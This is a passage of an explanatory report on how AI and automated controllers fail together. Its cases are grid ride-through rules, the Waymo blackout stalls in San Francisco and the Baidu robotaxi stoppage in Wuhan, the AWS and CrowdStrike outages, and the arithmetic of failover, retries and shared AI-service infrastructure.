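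NERC's first standards require sites to share data and coordinate their protection with the grid's, but a minimum ride-through requirement isn't expected until 2027. PJM already supplies about 10 GW of such load and forecasts additions of up to 30 GW by 2030. In September, one of its directors called the present way of operating "unsustainable" (PJM, 2026). PJM didn't want to wait for NERC's requirement, so on 16 November it filed its own proposal with FERC, which would impose ride-through rules from 16 January 2027 and give existing sites a year to comply (PJM, 2026). Some of those sites may not be able to comply quickly, since Savalia reports that certain changes would take several years.

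### When the responses are learned

All of these devices followed fixed settings that people had chosen, so FNN could count the inverters that used 50.2 Hz and give different types different limits, and NERC could ask data centres for their backup settings. A learned controller has no comparable list of settings. Its response may depend on dozens of current readings and on what happened a few minutes earlier, and each update may change how it responds.

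Engineers could instead estimate F by experiment, running each controller through the same worsening disturbance in a simulator and recording when it disconnects. For controllers that cut back gradually, F would be the average share of output withdrawn at each level of stress, and the condition for a runaway would be the same. But the estimate would hold only for the kinds of disturbance tested. As with Granovetter's crowd, a small error in F can change the outcome completely when k times the slope is close to 1. No estimate of this kind appears to have been published for learned controllers.

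Learned responses may also vary more than fixed ones, which would help. A thousand controllers trained on local data could easily have limits that are further apart than those a standards committee would set. Limits might not vary as much among controllers adapted from one base model, or among controllers from different firms that pursue the same goal using the same signal. Suppose 500 factories each use AI to schedule a battery that can draw 2 MW, and electricity becomes cheap at one o'clock. If all the batteries start charging within the same minute, demand jumps by 1,000 MW. As with the 50.2 Hz limit, the total would be too large even though each controller reacted reasonably.

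In many cases k is close to zero, so similar responses can't cause a runaway. A chlorine doser that loses its mobile link puts no extra strain on the network, so ten of them would fail together without making the outage worse. The feedback loop forms only when controllers affect something they all depend on, such as grid voltage or road space. Dosers could create such a loop if their software responded to a weak connection by sending every message several times.

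Of the remedies above, ride-through rules probably transfer best to AI controllers, because they specify what a controller must do, not how it decides. An inspector can check compliance by replaying a recorded disturbance, without understanding the model. Staggering controllers' limits is harder when nobody knows what those limits are. A Texan practice that Savalia describes might help with untested controllers. Under that practice, when a data centre's trip settings are in doubt, planners should assume that it disconnects from the grid if the voltage stays below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds, and that it stays disconnected for the rest of the simulation. Owners who can show that their site performs better get a more favourable assumption. Planners could treat untested AI controllers the same way, which would give their owners a reason to test them.

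Another option is to put a simple device between the learned controller and the switch that disconnects the equipment. The device would have a fixed limit and delay, different at each site, and would allow a disconnection only after the limit had been exceeded and the delay had elapsed. Engineers could then list and stagger those settings, as they did in Germany, regardless of how the learned controller behaved. The equipment would have to survive the delay, and it would still need a separate emergency trip for faults that could destroy it sooner.

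## Driverless fleets that stopped together

The closest observed cases to a correlated failure of AI controllers come from driverless taxis. These cars use learned models to decide how to steer, when to brake and whether a junction is clear, whereas the solar farms and data centres that disconnected together were following fixed settings. On 20 December 2025, cars from Waymo, Alphabet's taxi service, blocked streets in San Francisco during a power cut. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 cars from Apollo Go, the taxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in traffic in Wuhan.

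### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. At one point 130,000 customers had no power, according to Fortune (2025).

Waymo's engineers had designed the cars to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, where vehicles take turns to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, however, a car requests confirmation from a remote worker that it can go, and it waits at the junction for the answer. Answers usually come quickly, but that evening they were often slow.

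The times below come from two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees driverless taxi services. One is from Waymo (2026), and the other is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), which the agency prepared with the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo's cars begin to meet dark signals, with little trouble |
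| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because some of its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above the usual number, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo car on its route delays it by 40 minutes |
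| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car that is blocking the way to another fire, and one dispatcher is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | Reports of problem cars reach their peak |

Reports probably peaked after the suspension of rides because the cars still had to park or drive back to a depot, often through the same dark junctions.

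Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help, though in more than 96% of these the car eventually drove on by itself. Some later accounts misreported the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars, nearly twice the number in the area. Waymo says some of the stops had nothing to do with dark signals. Even if they all had, there would have been less than one long stop for every four signals crossed. Most cars handled most junctions, so a test of a single car at a dark signal would probably have looked reassuring.

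SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the Saturday before. A quarter of the 42 involved several cars. In seven, Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers handled 3,978 calls that day, when they would normally expect about 2,800, and also made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. The hotline calls took more than two and a half hours in total, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes.

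These figures are rough. SFMTA warns that it undercounted because its staff put services before record-keeping, and that it often can't separate the harm done by the cars from the harm done by the power cut. Waymo and the city also disagree on details, such as how many cars first responders moved by hand. Waymo knew of two, while the city had records of at least four such incidents.

### Whether the mobile network failed

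The evening may look like a real version of the invented city, where losing the mobile network stops the vehicles. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut had knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals, and warned that cars could lose contact with the people who assist them.

In its filing, Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests and doesn't mention a network fault. SFist's *Supervisor Mahmood Calls for Hearings Into Waymo* (2025) also reports the company's position that its cars can drive without a wireless signal and had been too cautious. The surge in requests is evidence that many cars were still connected, because staff can't receive requests from cars without a connection.

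Some of the other cars may still have lost their connection. To someone on the pavement, a car waiting for a busy worker looks the same as one waiting for a reply that will never arrive. Comparing the time and place of each stop with the record of failed mobile masts would help to settle this. Waymo reports such details to the commission but claims they are confidential, so the city hasn't seen them. The commission questioned Waymo at a conference on 9 January (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026) but appears to have published no finding of its own on the cause.

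It is established that the power cut put out the traffic signals, the cars sent more requests for help, and the help arrived late. It is plausible that a mobile network failure also contributed.

### The queue for a human answer

The remote staff are a supporting system too. On an ordinary day few cars need help at the same time, so a small team can serve a large fleet. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a report on a city hearing in March, puts the team at 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or about one for every 43. Waymo declined to give the ratio of operators to cars at that hearing, according to SFCTA (2026), the county's transport authority, so it is unclear how many operators were on duty in December.

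Such an arrangement can work well for years and then stop working within minutes. Suppose 1,000 cars share 20 remote workers, and each request takes a worker one minute, so the workers can answer 20 requests a minute. If each car sends a request once every two hours, about eight requests arrive each minute and the workers are idle more than half the time.

Now a blackout makes each car send a request after every five minutes of driving. The workers still answer 20 requests a minute, so answering one from each of the 1,000 cars takes 50 minutes. Each car therefore drives for five minutes and then waits for 45.

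| Driving time between requests | Length of a full cycle | Standing time per cycle | Cars moving at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 121 minutes | 1 minute | 992 |
| 1 hour | 61 minutes | 1 minute | 984 |
| 30 minutes | 50 minutes | 20 minutes | 600 |
| 5 minutes | 50 minutes | 45 minutes | 100 |

The table assumes that requests arrive evenly. Almost nothing changes until each car needs help more than about once every 50 minutes, so an operator watching the fleet might conclude that it was coping. Past that point the queue grows quickly. If the driving times vary randomly around five minutes, more than three-quarters of the cars are standing within ten minutes of the change. Recovery is slower. If the signals all came back at once but all 900 waiting cars still needed answers, the workers would take 45 minutes to clear the queue.

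A larger fleet doesn't get more people home in these conditions. With 2,000 cars and the same 20 workers, 100 cars would still be moving and 1,900 would be stopped. To keep 1,000 cars moving without a queue, the company would need about 167 workers, over eight times as many, and would have to find them during a blackout.

The disruption in San Francisco was much milder than this, since most cars crossed most junctions without sending a request, but the timing fits. Waymo's cars had few problems for about five hours and then many. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, gave the city's supervisors a similar explanation, blaming the scale of the blackout together with the cars' caution at fully dark signals. But each junction may also have become harder to judge, because the sun set at about the time the requests surged and the streets had been getting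 more congested, so the timing doesn't prove there was a threshold.

A car that stops at a junction can also lengthen the queue it is waiting in, because it makes the traffic around it less predictable, which may lead the next car to ask for confirmation too. In the voltage model, this would mean k was above zero. Waymo's figures can't show how large the effect was, but the company says some of the stops happened behind other stationary vehicles.

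The cars' dependency on remote workers is easy to miss because they hardly use them until something else fails. The two engineers shared by ten controllers had the same weakness, but the distances here are greater, with some of Waymo's remote workers in the Philippines. Bilal Mahmood, a San Francisco supervisor, asked how the city could rely on those workers in an emergency, and Jain replied that their location had made no difference. That may be right, since a worker in San Francisco would have faced the same queue. But if one team serves every city, a blackout in San Francisco could delay an answer to a car in another state that still has power.

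Other robotaxi operators around the world also rely on remote staff to varying degrees, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). In that article, the engineering professor Missy Cummings argues that the outage showed a need to regulate how operators use remote staff. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, described the evening to Fortune (2025) as a failure of operational management. The queue supports that view, because the fleet could stop even if each car followed its instructions correctly.

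### What Waymo changed, and what has tested it

Waymo introduced the confirmation checks early on as a precaution, and it says they worked in smaller outages. It can now mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there treat dark signals as ordinary and request confirmation less often. This change helps most in the example, where the 20 workers would be enough if each car requested confirmation once an hour instead of every five minutes. Waymo has also set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals so it can respond sooner.

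Marking a region works only if the message reaches the cars, and the network that carries it may be failing too. The message is meant to change the behaviour of every car in the region at once, so a mistaken one would also affect them all.

Waymo told the March hearing that it had also given its hotline staff more training and begun sorting problems by urgency. It would not say how many extra staff it had hired, and it declined to commit to feeding the fire department's "avoid the area" warnings directly into its cars' software. From July 2026, a state law requires operators to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds.

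The hotline had already failed during another emergency, on 8 June 2025. Dispatchers called it five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without an effective response, until the mayor sent Waymo a text message. The hotline failed again during the blackout six months later, even though the city had already had the kind of medium-sized failure that Christiano feared might never happen and so never alert anyone.

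No later power cut of similar size appears to have tested the changes. Several other events have tested parts of Waymo's planning.

On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks. Dozens of Waymo cars stalled in the traffic afterwards, and some ran out of charge while idling and had to wait for tow trucks, according to The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). Waymo blamed severe congestion, the number of travellers and unplanned road closures. *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026) reports that some people were stuck behind the cars for more than three hours. No supporting system had failed, unless the road counts as one. The cars shared a few crowded streets, and each car that stopped left less room for the others.

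Twelve days later, Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to California's transport secretary about both the blackout and the fireworks, asking for statewide standards for driverless cars at major events and in emergencies (SFCTA, *Executive Director's Report*, 2026). SFMTA had already asked for mandatory emergency plans that Waymo and its competitors would rehearse with the city and expand as their fleets grew. Waymo said in January that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission to address in its current proceeding. The queue is evidence for SFMTA's view that plans should expand with fleets, since a plan that suits 800 cars may be useless for 4,000.

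Waymo's service fared better in the floods of 18 November 2026. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) lists at least two cars that stalled on flooded streets, including one that blocked traffic. Waymo had followed the storm, reduced its fleet beforehand and suspended the service at about 11 a.m. This was a sensible use of the forecast because it left fewer cars on the road that could be stranded. The example is less relevant to a substation fire, which comes without a forecast.

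A week before the floods, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had banned Waymo's cars from freeways after they repeatedly drove into construction zones, including one case in which three cars entered the same closure, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. These similar cars apparently made the same mistake in the same place, much like the two waterworks with copies of one model, and nothing suggests that they had lost a supporting system. The ban was also a shared event, because one order took every Waymo car off the state's freeways, including those that had never driven into a construction zone.

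### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Less is known about the stoppage in Wuhan, but it looks more like the failure of a single shared system. Calls to the police began at about 9 p.m. Cars had stopped at junctions and on elevated highways, and The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes some stopped in the middle lane of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that some passengers waited for hours. Online videos showed other vehicles hitting stopped cars from behind. The police reported no injuries.

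Firstpost's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by system failure* reports that the police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" and said they were still investigating. That description fits most possible causes. Apollo Go's customer service staff mentioned network abnormalities, according to the trade site EVMagz. Industry analysts quoted in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggested that a cloud communication or software fault might have triggered a "safe stop", in which a car halts because it can't confirm that it can drive safely. Neither Baidu nor the authorities appear to have published a cause since then.

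The cause matters because each possible cause calls for a different remedy. If the cars lost a mobile network, a second network might have kept them going. If Baidu's own servers failed, a second network would not have helped. If a software fault reached every car, neither spare networks nor spare servers would have helped, and running different versions in different parts of the fleet would have been better protection. An ordinary mobile outage would also have affected other people in Wuhan, so investigators should at least be able to tell whether one occurred.

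Under all three explanations, the safe stop may have worked as its designers intended. The trouble came from a hundred cars using it at once, and other fallbacks designed for a single machine have the same weakness.

Apollo Go suspended its service throughout Wuhan, then gradually restored it. In April, China suspended new permits for driverless vehicles. The pause limits how many cars the next failure can stop, but it doesn't remove any dependency shared by the cars already on the road.

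### How far these cases carry over

The two stoppages involved only two companies, and neither caused any reported deaths. Waymo resumed service the next day except where the power was still out. This kind of failure is unusually low-risk because a car can stop when its controller can't determine what to do. A waterworks, by contrast, has to keep supplying water, and if a controller at a power station fails, a person or another system may have only seconds to take over.

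In San Francisco, the cars also detected their own uncertainty and requested help. A controller that misreads its situation and carries on would create no queue of requests and trigger no alert about a rise in them. The blackout is therefore good evidence about fallbacks that many machines share, but little evidence about learned systems that operate outside their training distribution without any sign of it.

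Each fleet had a single owner, which could see all of its cars and suspend the whole service with one decision. In the invented city, the signals, waterworks and delivery vehicles have three different owners. Nobody there could see all three failures together or order all three systems to stop, so a stoppage of the same size might last longer.

Permanent damage would require a loop in which the stopped machines hold up the repair of whatever stopped them. Something close to this happened on a small scale in San Francisco. The Waymo car that firefighters had to move themselves at about 2:20 p.m. was in the way of extra crews needed at the burning substation, the source of the blackout. The delay was probably short.

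## Shared clouds, data centres and AI models

A fault in Baidu's own servers may have caused the Wuhan stoppage. Smaller firms that run controllers often rent their servers, many from the same few companies, so controllers run by different firms can depend on the same server provider as well as the same mobile network.

Suppose the waterworks in the invented city needs to set its chlorine dose. A device at the plant collects the readings and sends them over the mobile network. A naming service looks up the numerical address of the model's host. An identity service checks that the plant has permission to use the model. The host runs the model in a cloud region, which is a group of data centres in one area, and sends back the dose. A software update can change any of these layers.

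A fault in the plant's device normally affects only that plant, but faults in the other layers have affected many users at once. Tauschek's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* describes the network and Google Cloud failures below, and OpenAI reported the failure at the model host.

| Layer | A fault that reached many users |
|---|---|
| Network | In 2019 the carrier Verizon passed on wrong routes from a small network and sent large volumes of traffic down an unsuitable path |
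| Naming service | In October 2025 an Amazon database service lost its address |
| Identity service | The same failure stopped some customers signing in to regions that were otherwise working |
| Cloud | In June 2025 Google Cloud copied a settings update with blank fields around the world within seconds, and many of its services returned errors for about three hours |
| Model host | In July 2026 OpenAI sent too much ChatGPT traffic to a small part of its capacity, and some users couldn't load the site for about 40 minutes |
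| Software updates | In July 2024 a faulty security update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers |

### The AWS failure of October 2025

The database service was DynamoDB, which belongs to Amazon Web Services (AWS) and supports many of AWS's other services in Northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the programs that update DynamoDB's address records. One program regularly writes a new list of the machines that should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three copies of a second program, in three separate locations, each try to put the latest list into those records. AWS runs three copies so that updates can continue if one fails.

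On the night of 19 October, one copy was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, but it didn't check again. Meanwhile, a second copy applied a much newer list and began deleting old ones. The slow copy then replaced the newer list with its own, which the second copy's clean-up deleted because it was many generations out of date. That list was by then in use, so deleting it left DynamoDB's address record empty. The deletion also blocked all three copies from applying another list, so engineers had to repair the record by hand.

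| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | The address record goes empty and new connections to DynamoDB fail |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers identify the address records as the source |
| 2:25 a.m. | They restore the records, but AWS still can't start new virtual servers |
| 5:28 a.m. | New servers begin to start again, with a backlog of network settings |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers turn off an automatic failover that is removing healthy machines |
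| 2:20 p.m. | The disruption ends |

The original fault lasted a little over two and a half hours, but its after-effects lasted almost twelve more. The program that manages AWS's physical servers has to renew a short lease on each one, and renewals depend on the DynamoDB database. Many leases expired while the database was down. When it came back, the program tried to renew them all, but there were so many that renewals timed out and went back into the queue. AWS, which calls this "congestive collapse", had no established procedure for recovering from it. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted the machines involved.

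A failover problem followed because new servers were going into service before their network settings arrived. As a result, health checks sometimes marked working servers as faulty and removed them, then put them back when the next check passed. This switching overloaded the health-check system, which triggered an automatic failover (moving work away from a location that appears to have failed) and took more working capacity out of service.

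The effect on a controller in the cloud would have depended on details its owner might never have considered. Virtual servers that were already running kept working throughout, so a controller on one of them could have continued all night if it didn't need DynamoDB or another affected service. A controller that started a new server for each job would have stopped. Running in another region didn't always avoid the problem either. For about an hour and a half, some users of an AWS data-analysis service couldn't run queries in any region, because a defect made the service check their identity in Virginia.

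AWS's customer support site switched to another region as planned, but an account system then returned invalid responses, and the site locked out legitimate customers. AWS had designed the site to bypass that system if it failed to respond, but not if its responses were wrong. The AI agents in the earlier fault tests had the same weakness, since they recovered less well from plausible wrong results than from plain errors.

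AWS did not mention learned models in its account of the failure. In an opinion piece for SiliconANGLE, *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), the Cisco executive Joe Vaccaro argues that AI agents managing servers will produce more failures of this kind. In his hypothetical example, one agent doubles a database's capacity while another detects waste and starts merging its servers. The AWS programs failed in a similar way, but they followed fixed rules that engineers could at least read afterwards.

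### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers. In 2024 it released new versions of the program in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out small files of rules for spotting new attack techniques, but not in stages.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of those files crashed Windows. In February 2024 the company introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but its security software supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm at first because the tests and the first rules accepted anything in the last field, so the software never read the missing value. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a specific match in that field. A checking program approved the rule because it was written as if all 21 values would be supplied.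 Customers' computers tried to read the 21st value, ran past the end of the list and crashed. The whole computer went down because the security software runs in the core of the operating system.

The file was live for 78 minutes, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Macs, Linux machines and computers that were offline at the time were not affected. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the crash hit fewer than 1% of Windows machines but had broad economic effects because of who used them. Withdrawing the file didn't repair computers that had already crashed. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*, the recommended fix had to be applied by hand on each machine unless its owner could automate the process. Ten days later, about 99% of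 the usual number of computers were online.

This was a common-cause failure, since no computer caused another to crash. CrowdStrike responded by adding the missing checks, releasing rule files in stages and giving customers more control over when they receive them. If the first stage had contained 1% of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. However, releasing in stages means the other 99% wait longer for protection against a new attack.

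Releasing an update in stages works well for a fault that crashes a computer almost at once. It would work less well for a fault that makes a chlorine doser misjudge very cold, muddy water. If the supplier released an update with that fault in summer, it could pass every stage and reach every plant months before anyone noticed the problem.

### How failover and retries spread an outage

Suppose three equal suppliers host AI models, and each uses 70% of its capacity. If one fails, its customers' software switches to the other two, which must then each run at 105% of capacity. If one of those fails under the load, the last would need to run at 210%. Failover has then turned a common-cause failure among one supplier's customers into a cascade that affects the customers of all three.

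If one of n equal suppliers fails, the others can carry the total load only if nL ≤ (n − 1)C, where C is each supplier's capacity and L is its load before the failure. Each supplier's load before the failure must therefore be at most (n − 1)/n of its capacity.

| Equal suppliers | Highest load that survives one loss | Spare capacity needed, as a share of demand |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 67% | 50% |
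| 5 | 80% | 25% |
| 10 | 90% | 11% |

Suppliers differ in size, which makes the loss of the largest one much harder to absorb. If one supplier carries 60% of the traffic and two others carry 20% each, losing the largest multiplies the others' load by 2.5. They would normally have to run at no more than 40% of capacity to be able to take on that load.

Retrying rejected requests makes a small overload worse. Suppose a supplier can answer 100 requests a second and receives 105, and customers' software retries each rejected request up to three times. If every attempt has the same chance of rejection, the supplier soon receives about 188 attempts a second. It can still answer 100 of them if rejecting the rest takes no work. But if each rejection takes a tenth as much work as an answer, the attempts rise to about 258 a second and the supplier answers only 82, compared with 99 if there were no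 retries.

The usual remedy is to wait longer after each failed attempt and add a random delay so that customers don't all retry at once. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) calls this critical for preventing "cascading retry storms" when customers switch to a backup supplier with strict limits. Pandey and Singh both work for a company that sells software for managing AI models, but the arithmetic supports their claim. Strict limits also protect the backup supplier's existing customers, but they do this by refusing new arrivals, who may have been relying on that supplier as their backup.

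### How often AI services fail, and whether they fail together

*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) uses the status pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI to measure outages up to August 2024. The median incident lasted about an hour, more than 90% were over within ten hours, and between 6% and 8% lasted more than a day. Nordic APIs' *API Reliability Report 2026* (2026), which covers 215 online services of many kinds, gives a median of about 90 minutes and warns of rare, very long outages. A waterworks that can safely hold its last dose for an hour would therefore outlast only about half of the AI companies' incidents.

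Services from one company often failed together. When one of Anthropic's three services had an outage, each of the others had at least an 80% chance of having one on the same day. OpenAI kept its services better separated, and only 8% of its incidents affected all four of its services.

Chu and colleagues saw no correlation between different companies' services and suggested using one as a backup for another. Their counts support this best for the companies' APIs, the connections that other software uses to reach the models. Anthropic's API had outages on 25 days, and OpenAI's failed on one of them, compared with about two expected from its average rate. The evidence for the chatbots is less clear. ChatGPT had outages on 7 of Claude's 29 outage days, or 24%, compared with 11% of all days in its own longer record. Part of that gap is probably because both companies have more incidents on weekdays.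 If every outage had fallen on a weekday, four or five shared days would be expected by chance. Two one-hour outages can also fall on the same day without overlapping.

These records are more than two years old, and the companies have since changed where they run their models. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives newer figures. Over the 90 days to early September 2026, the companies reported uptime of 99.94% for OpenAI's APIs and 99.5% for Anthropic's. If the two failed independently at these rates, both would be down at the same time for less than two minutes a year. A one-hour shared fault once every ten years would add an average of six minutes a year, more than three times as much.

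The reported figures also evidently leave out some kinds of incidents. OpenAI listed 100% uptime for its coding tool Codex one day after an incident that affected four Codex components. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's language-model services, which makes it more important to know which companies share infrastructure.

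### Three chatbots down on one morning

On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had outages within a few hours. In *AI* (2026), Duke University's IT department (Duke OIT), which supports OpenAI's and Anthropic's services, reported problems with both. The times and explanations below come from the companies, as reported by Tauschek and by Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

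| Service | Pacific time | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 6:26 to 9:16 a.m. | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | 6:30 to shortly after 10 a.m. | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | From 7:43 a.m., with a fix at about 8:17 and the incident closed at 9:55 | A routing error |

ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reports early speculation by users of the social network X that the Memphis outage stopped both Grok and Claude, and that their users then moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners", and Anthropic is known to rent computers from it in Memphis. According to Ji's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, the contract covers all of a data centre called Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 AI chips and 300 megawatts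 of capacity.

Outages at three companies on the same morning are fairly weak evidence of a shared cause, because incidents can overlap by chance. Suppose each company has a three-hour incident every four days, which is close to what Chu and colleagues measured for ChatGPT and Claude. If the incidents happen at random times, all three companies will have one at the same time about once every four years. If the incidents all happen within the same twelve hours of the day, this will happen about once a year, though many of those incidents would be too minor for the news.

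The start times of the Claude and Grok outages are better evidence, since the published times are within seven minutes of each other. Under the same assumptions, a Claude incident would begin that close to a given Grok incident about one time in 400, or once every four or five years. Together with the contract, this makes a shared cause for those two outages plausible.

A link between the SpaceXAI and Anthropic incidents isn't established, however. SpaceXAI didn't name the affected partners, and Anthropic didn't say where its infrastructure issue occurred. Six days earlier, Anthropic had blamed an unnamed cloud provider for a different incident, so it does sometimes attribute problems to outside companies. "Memphis" may also mean more than one building. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, quotes Elon Musk as saying that SpaceXAI had moved its own training to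 Colossus 2 before leasing out Colossus 1.

The link to ChatGPT is weaker. ChatGPT's problems began more than an hour later, and OpenAI gave a separate cause. In July, a routing change had already overloaded part of the service without an influx of users from other companies' services. Third-party monitoring recorded more failures at Google's Gemini between about 7:45 and 8:15 a.m., while ChatGPT was failing. People switching services could explain those failures, but Google confirmed no incident.

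Other suspected causes were not confirmed either. Notebookcheck found no entry in Microsoft's public record for the cloud region that many reports had blamed, and the network company Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were working normally. Xinhua and eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* both left open whether the outages had a common cause.

Anthropic or SpaceXAI could settle the main point by publishing a detailed report that identifies which Claude models were running in the failed building. AWS has committed to publishing such reports after its largest failures and keeping them available for at least five years. Only about 6% of the AI incidents that Chu and colleagues studied had any published analysis afterwards.

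The contract belongs in a list of dependencies even if it had nothing to do with that morning. Musk said that SpaceXAI may take the computers back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison assumes that Musk would decide what counts as such harm, and calls this a new supply chain risk. In Rinaldi and colleagues' scheme it is a logical link, because a decision could take away the computing capacity while every machine was still working.

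### A bad week in November

The cluster of American outages in November 2026 involved more organisations and had even less in common (Deutscher, 2026, *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*; Walker, 2026, *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*).

| Date | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft's email service, for nearly a day | Two software bugs, with rising traffic and reduced capacity |
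| 13 November | Air traffic communications and radar data, with more than 12,000 flights cancelled | A router in Arkansas, and a flood of traffic on old equipment |
| 16 November | Some JPMorgan Chase banking services | An internal software bug |
| 16 November | United Airlines' applications for pilots, for 30 minutes | An unspecified technology problem |
| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency | Not given |

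Experts told Walker that the outages were probably unconnected, although many people online suspected an attack by AI agents. The US Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, said officials had looked closely at the outages and ruled out cyberattacks. The outage-tracking site Downdetector received nearly six million US problem reports in a week, the most in a year. But the previous 30 days had only three major outages, compared with a typical five. If three outages occur at random times in 30 days, there is about a 14% chance that all three fall within seven days of each other, so a cluster like this isn't remarkable.

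The outages may still have been linked by pressure to patch software quickly. AI models have been finding vulnerabilities by the thousand, so companies are patching faster and with less testing. Clayton gave this as the authorities' explanation. Such pressure would make failures correlated even without a shared supplier, much as a heatwave does. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, disagreed and told Walker that these were ordinary cascading failures with nothing to do with AI-written code. Microsoft's outage supports the cascading part of that view, because its servers were overwhelmed during recovery. Testing the patching explanation would require comparing failure rates after rushed and unhurried patches, and five incidents with brief explanations aren't enough for that.

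### Remedies and the layers they share

Spare capacity is expensive at the scale of modern AI. If a company had two sites the size of Colossus 1 and wanted either one to be able to carry the full load alone, it would have to leave the equivalent of 300 megawatts of computing unused on an ordinary day. It can keep less in reserve if it ranks its customers' requests and makes some of them wait. AWS did this during its recovery, delaying background jobs so that urgent requests could get through. A model host could similarly put a request to set a chlorine dose ahead of a request to plan a holiday, but only if it could tell them apart.

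Having a backup supplier ready takes more than a second subscription. Tauschek advises customers to test the backup on their real tasks and to keep its contract, login details and reserved capacity ready for use. Pandey and Singh warn that simple failover keeps the service running but silently drops the conversation so far. A doser that had been lowering its dose for an hour might restart with no record of having done so. Even a smooth switch doesn't remove the errors that different models share.

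Two suppliers may also rely on the same infrastructure. When Google Cloud failed in June 2025, Cloudflare lost several services, including one that runs AI models, for almost two and a half hours. The cause was a Cloudflare storage system that depended on an outside provider, which had failed along with Google Cloud. A customer using Cloudflare as a backup for Google Cloud could have lost both.

Running a model on site removes most of these layers. Notebookcheck mentions a free language model that needs 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, which an ordinary office can afford, though such models are weaker than the large hosted ones. A model that only predicts chemical doses can be much smaller. But the plant has to maintain its own computer, and may well have more downtime in total than a large host would.

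| What fails | A second model supplier | A second region of the same cloud | A model on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier's model service | Helps, if it has room | Rarely helps | Helps |
| One cloud region | Helps, unless both suppliers use it | Helps, unless sign-in depends on the failed region | Helps |
| A cloud company's worldwide settings | Helps, unless both suppliers rent from it | Doesn't help | Helps |
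| An update to software that every site uses | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | Helps only if the site delays its updates |
| The plant's own data link | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | Helps if the sensors have their own cables |
| Power at the plant | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | Helps only with a generator |

The entries for an on-site model are correct only if it can run alone, and the only way to be sure is to disconnect it. Tauschek recommends exercises in which staff switch off a model supplier, a cloud region or an identity service and watch what happens. Staff at a plant that has never tried this might find out during an outage that their local model has to contact a remote licence server before it will start.

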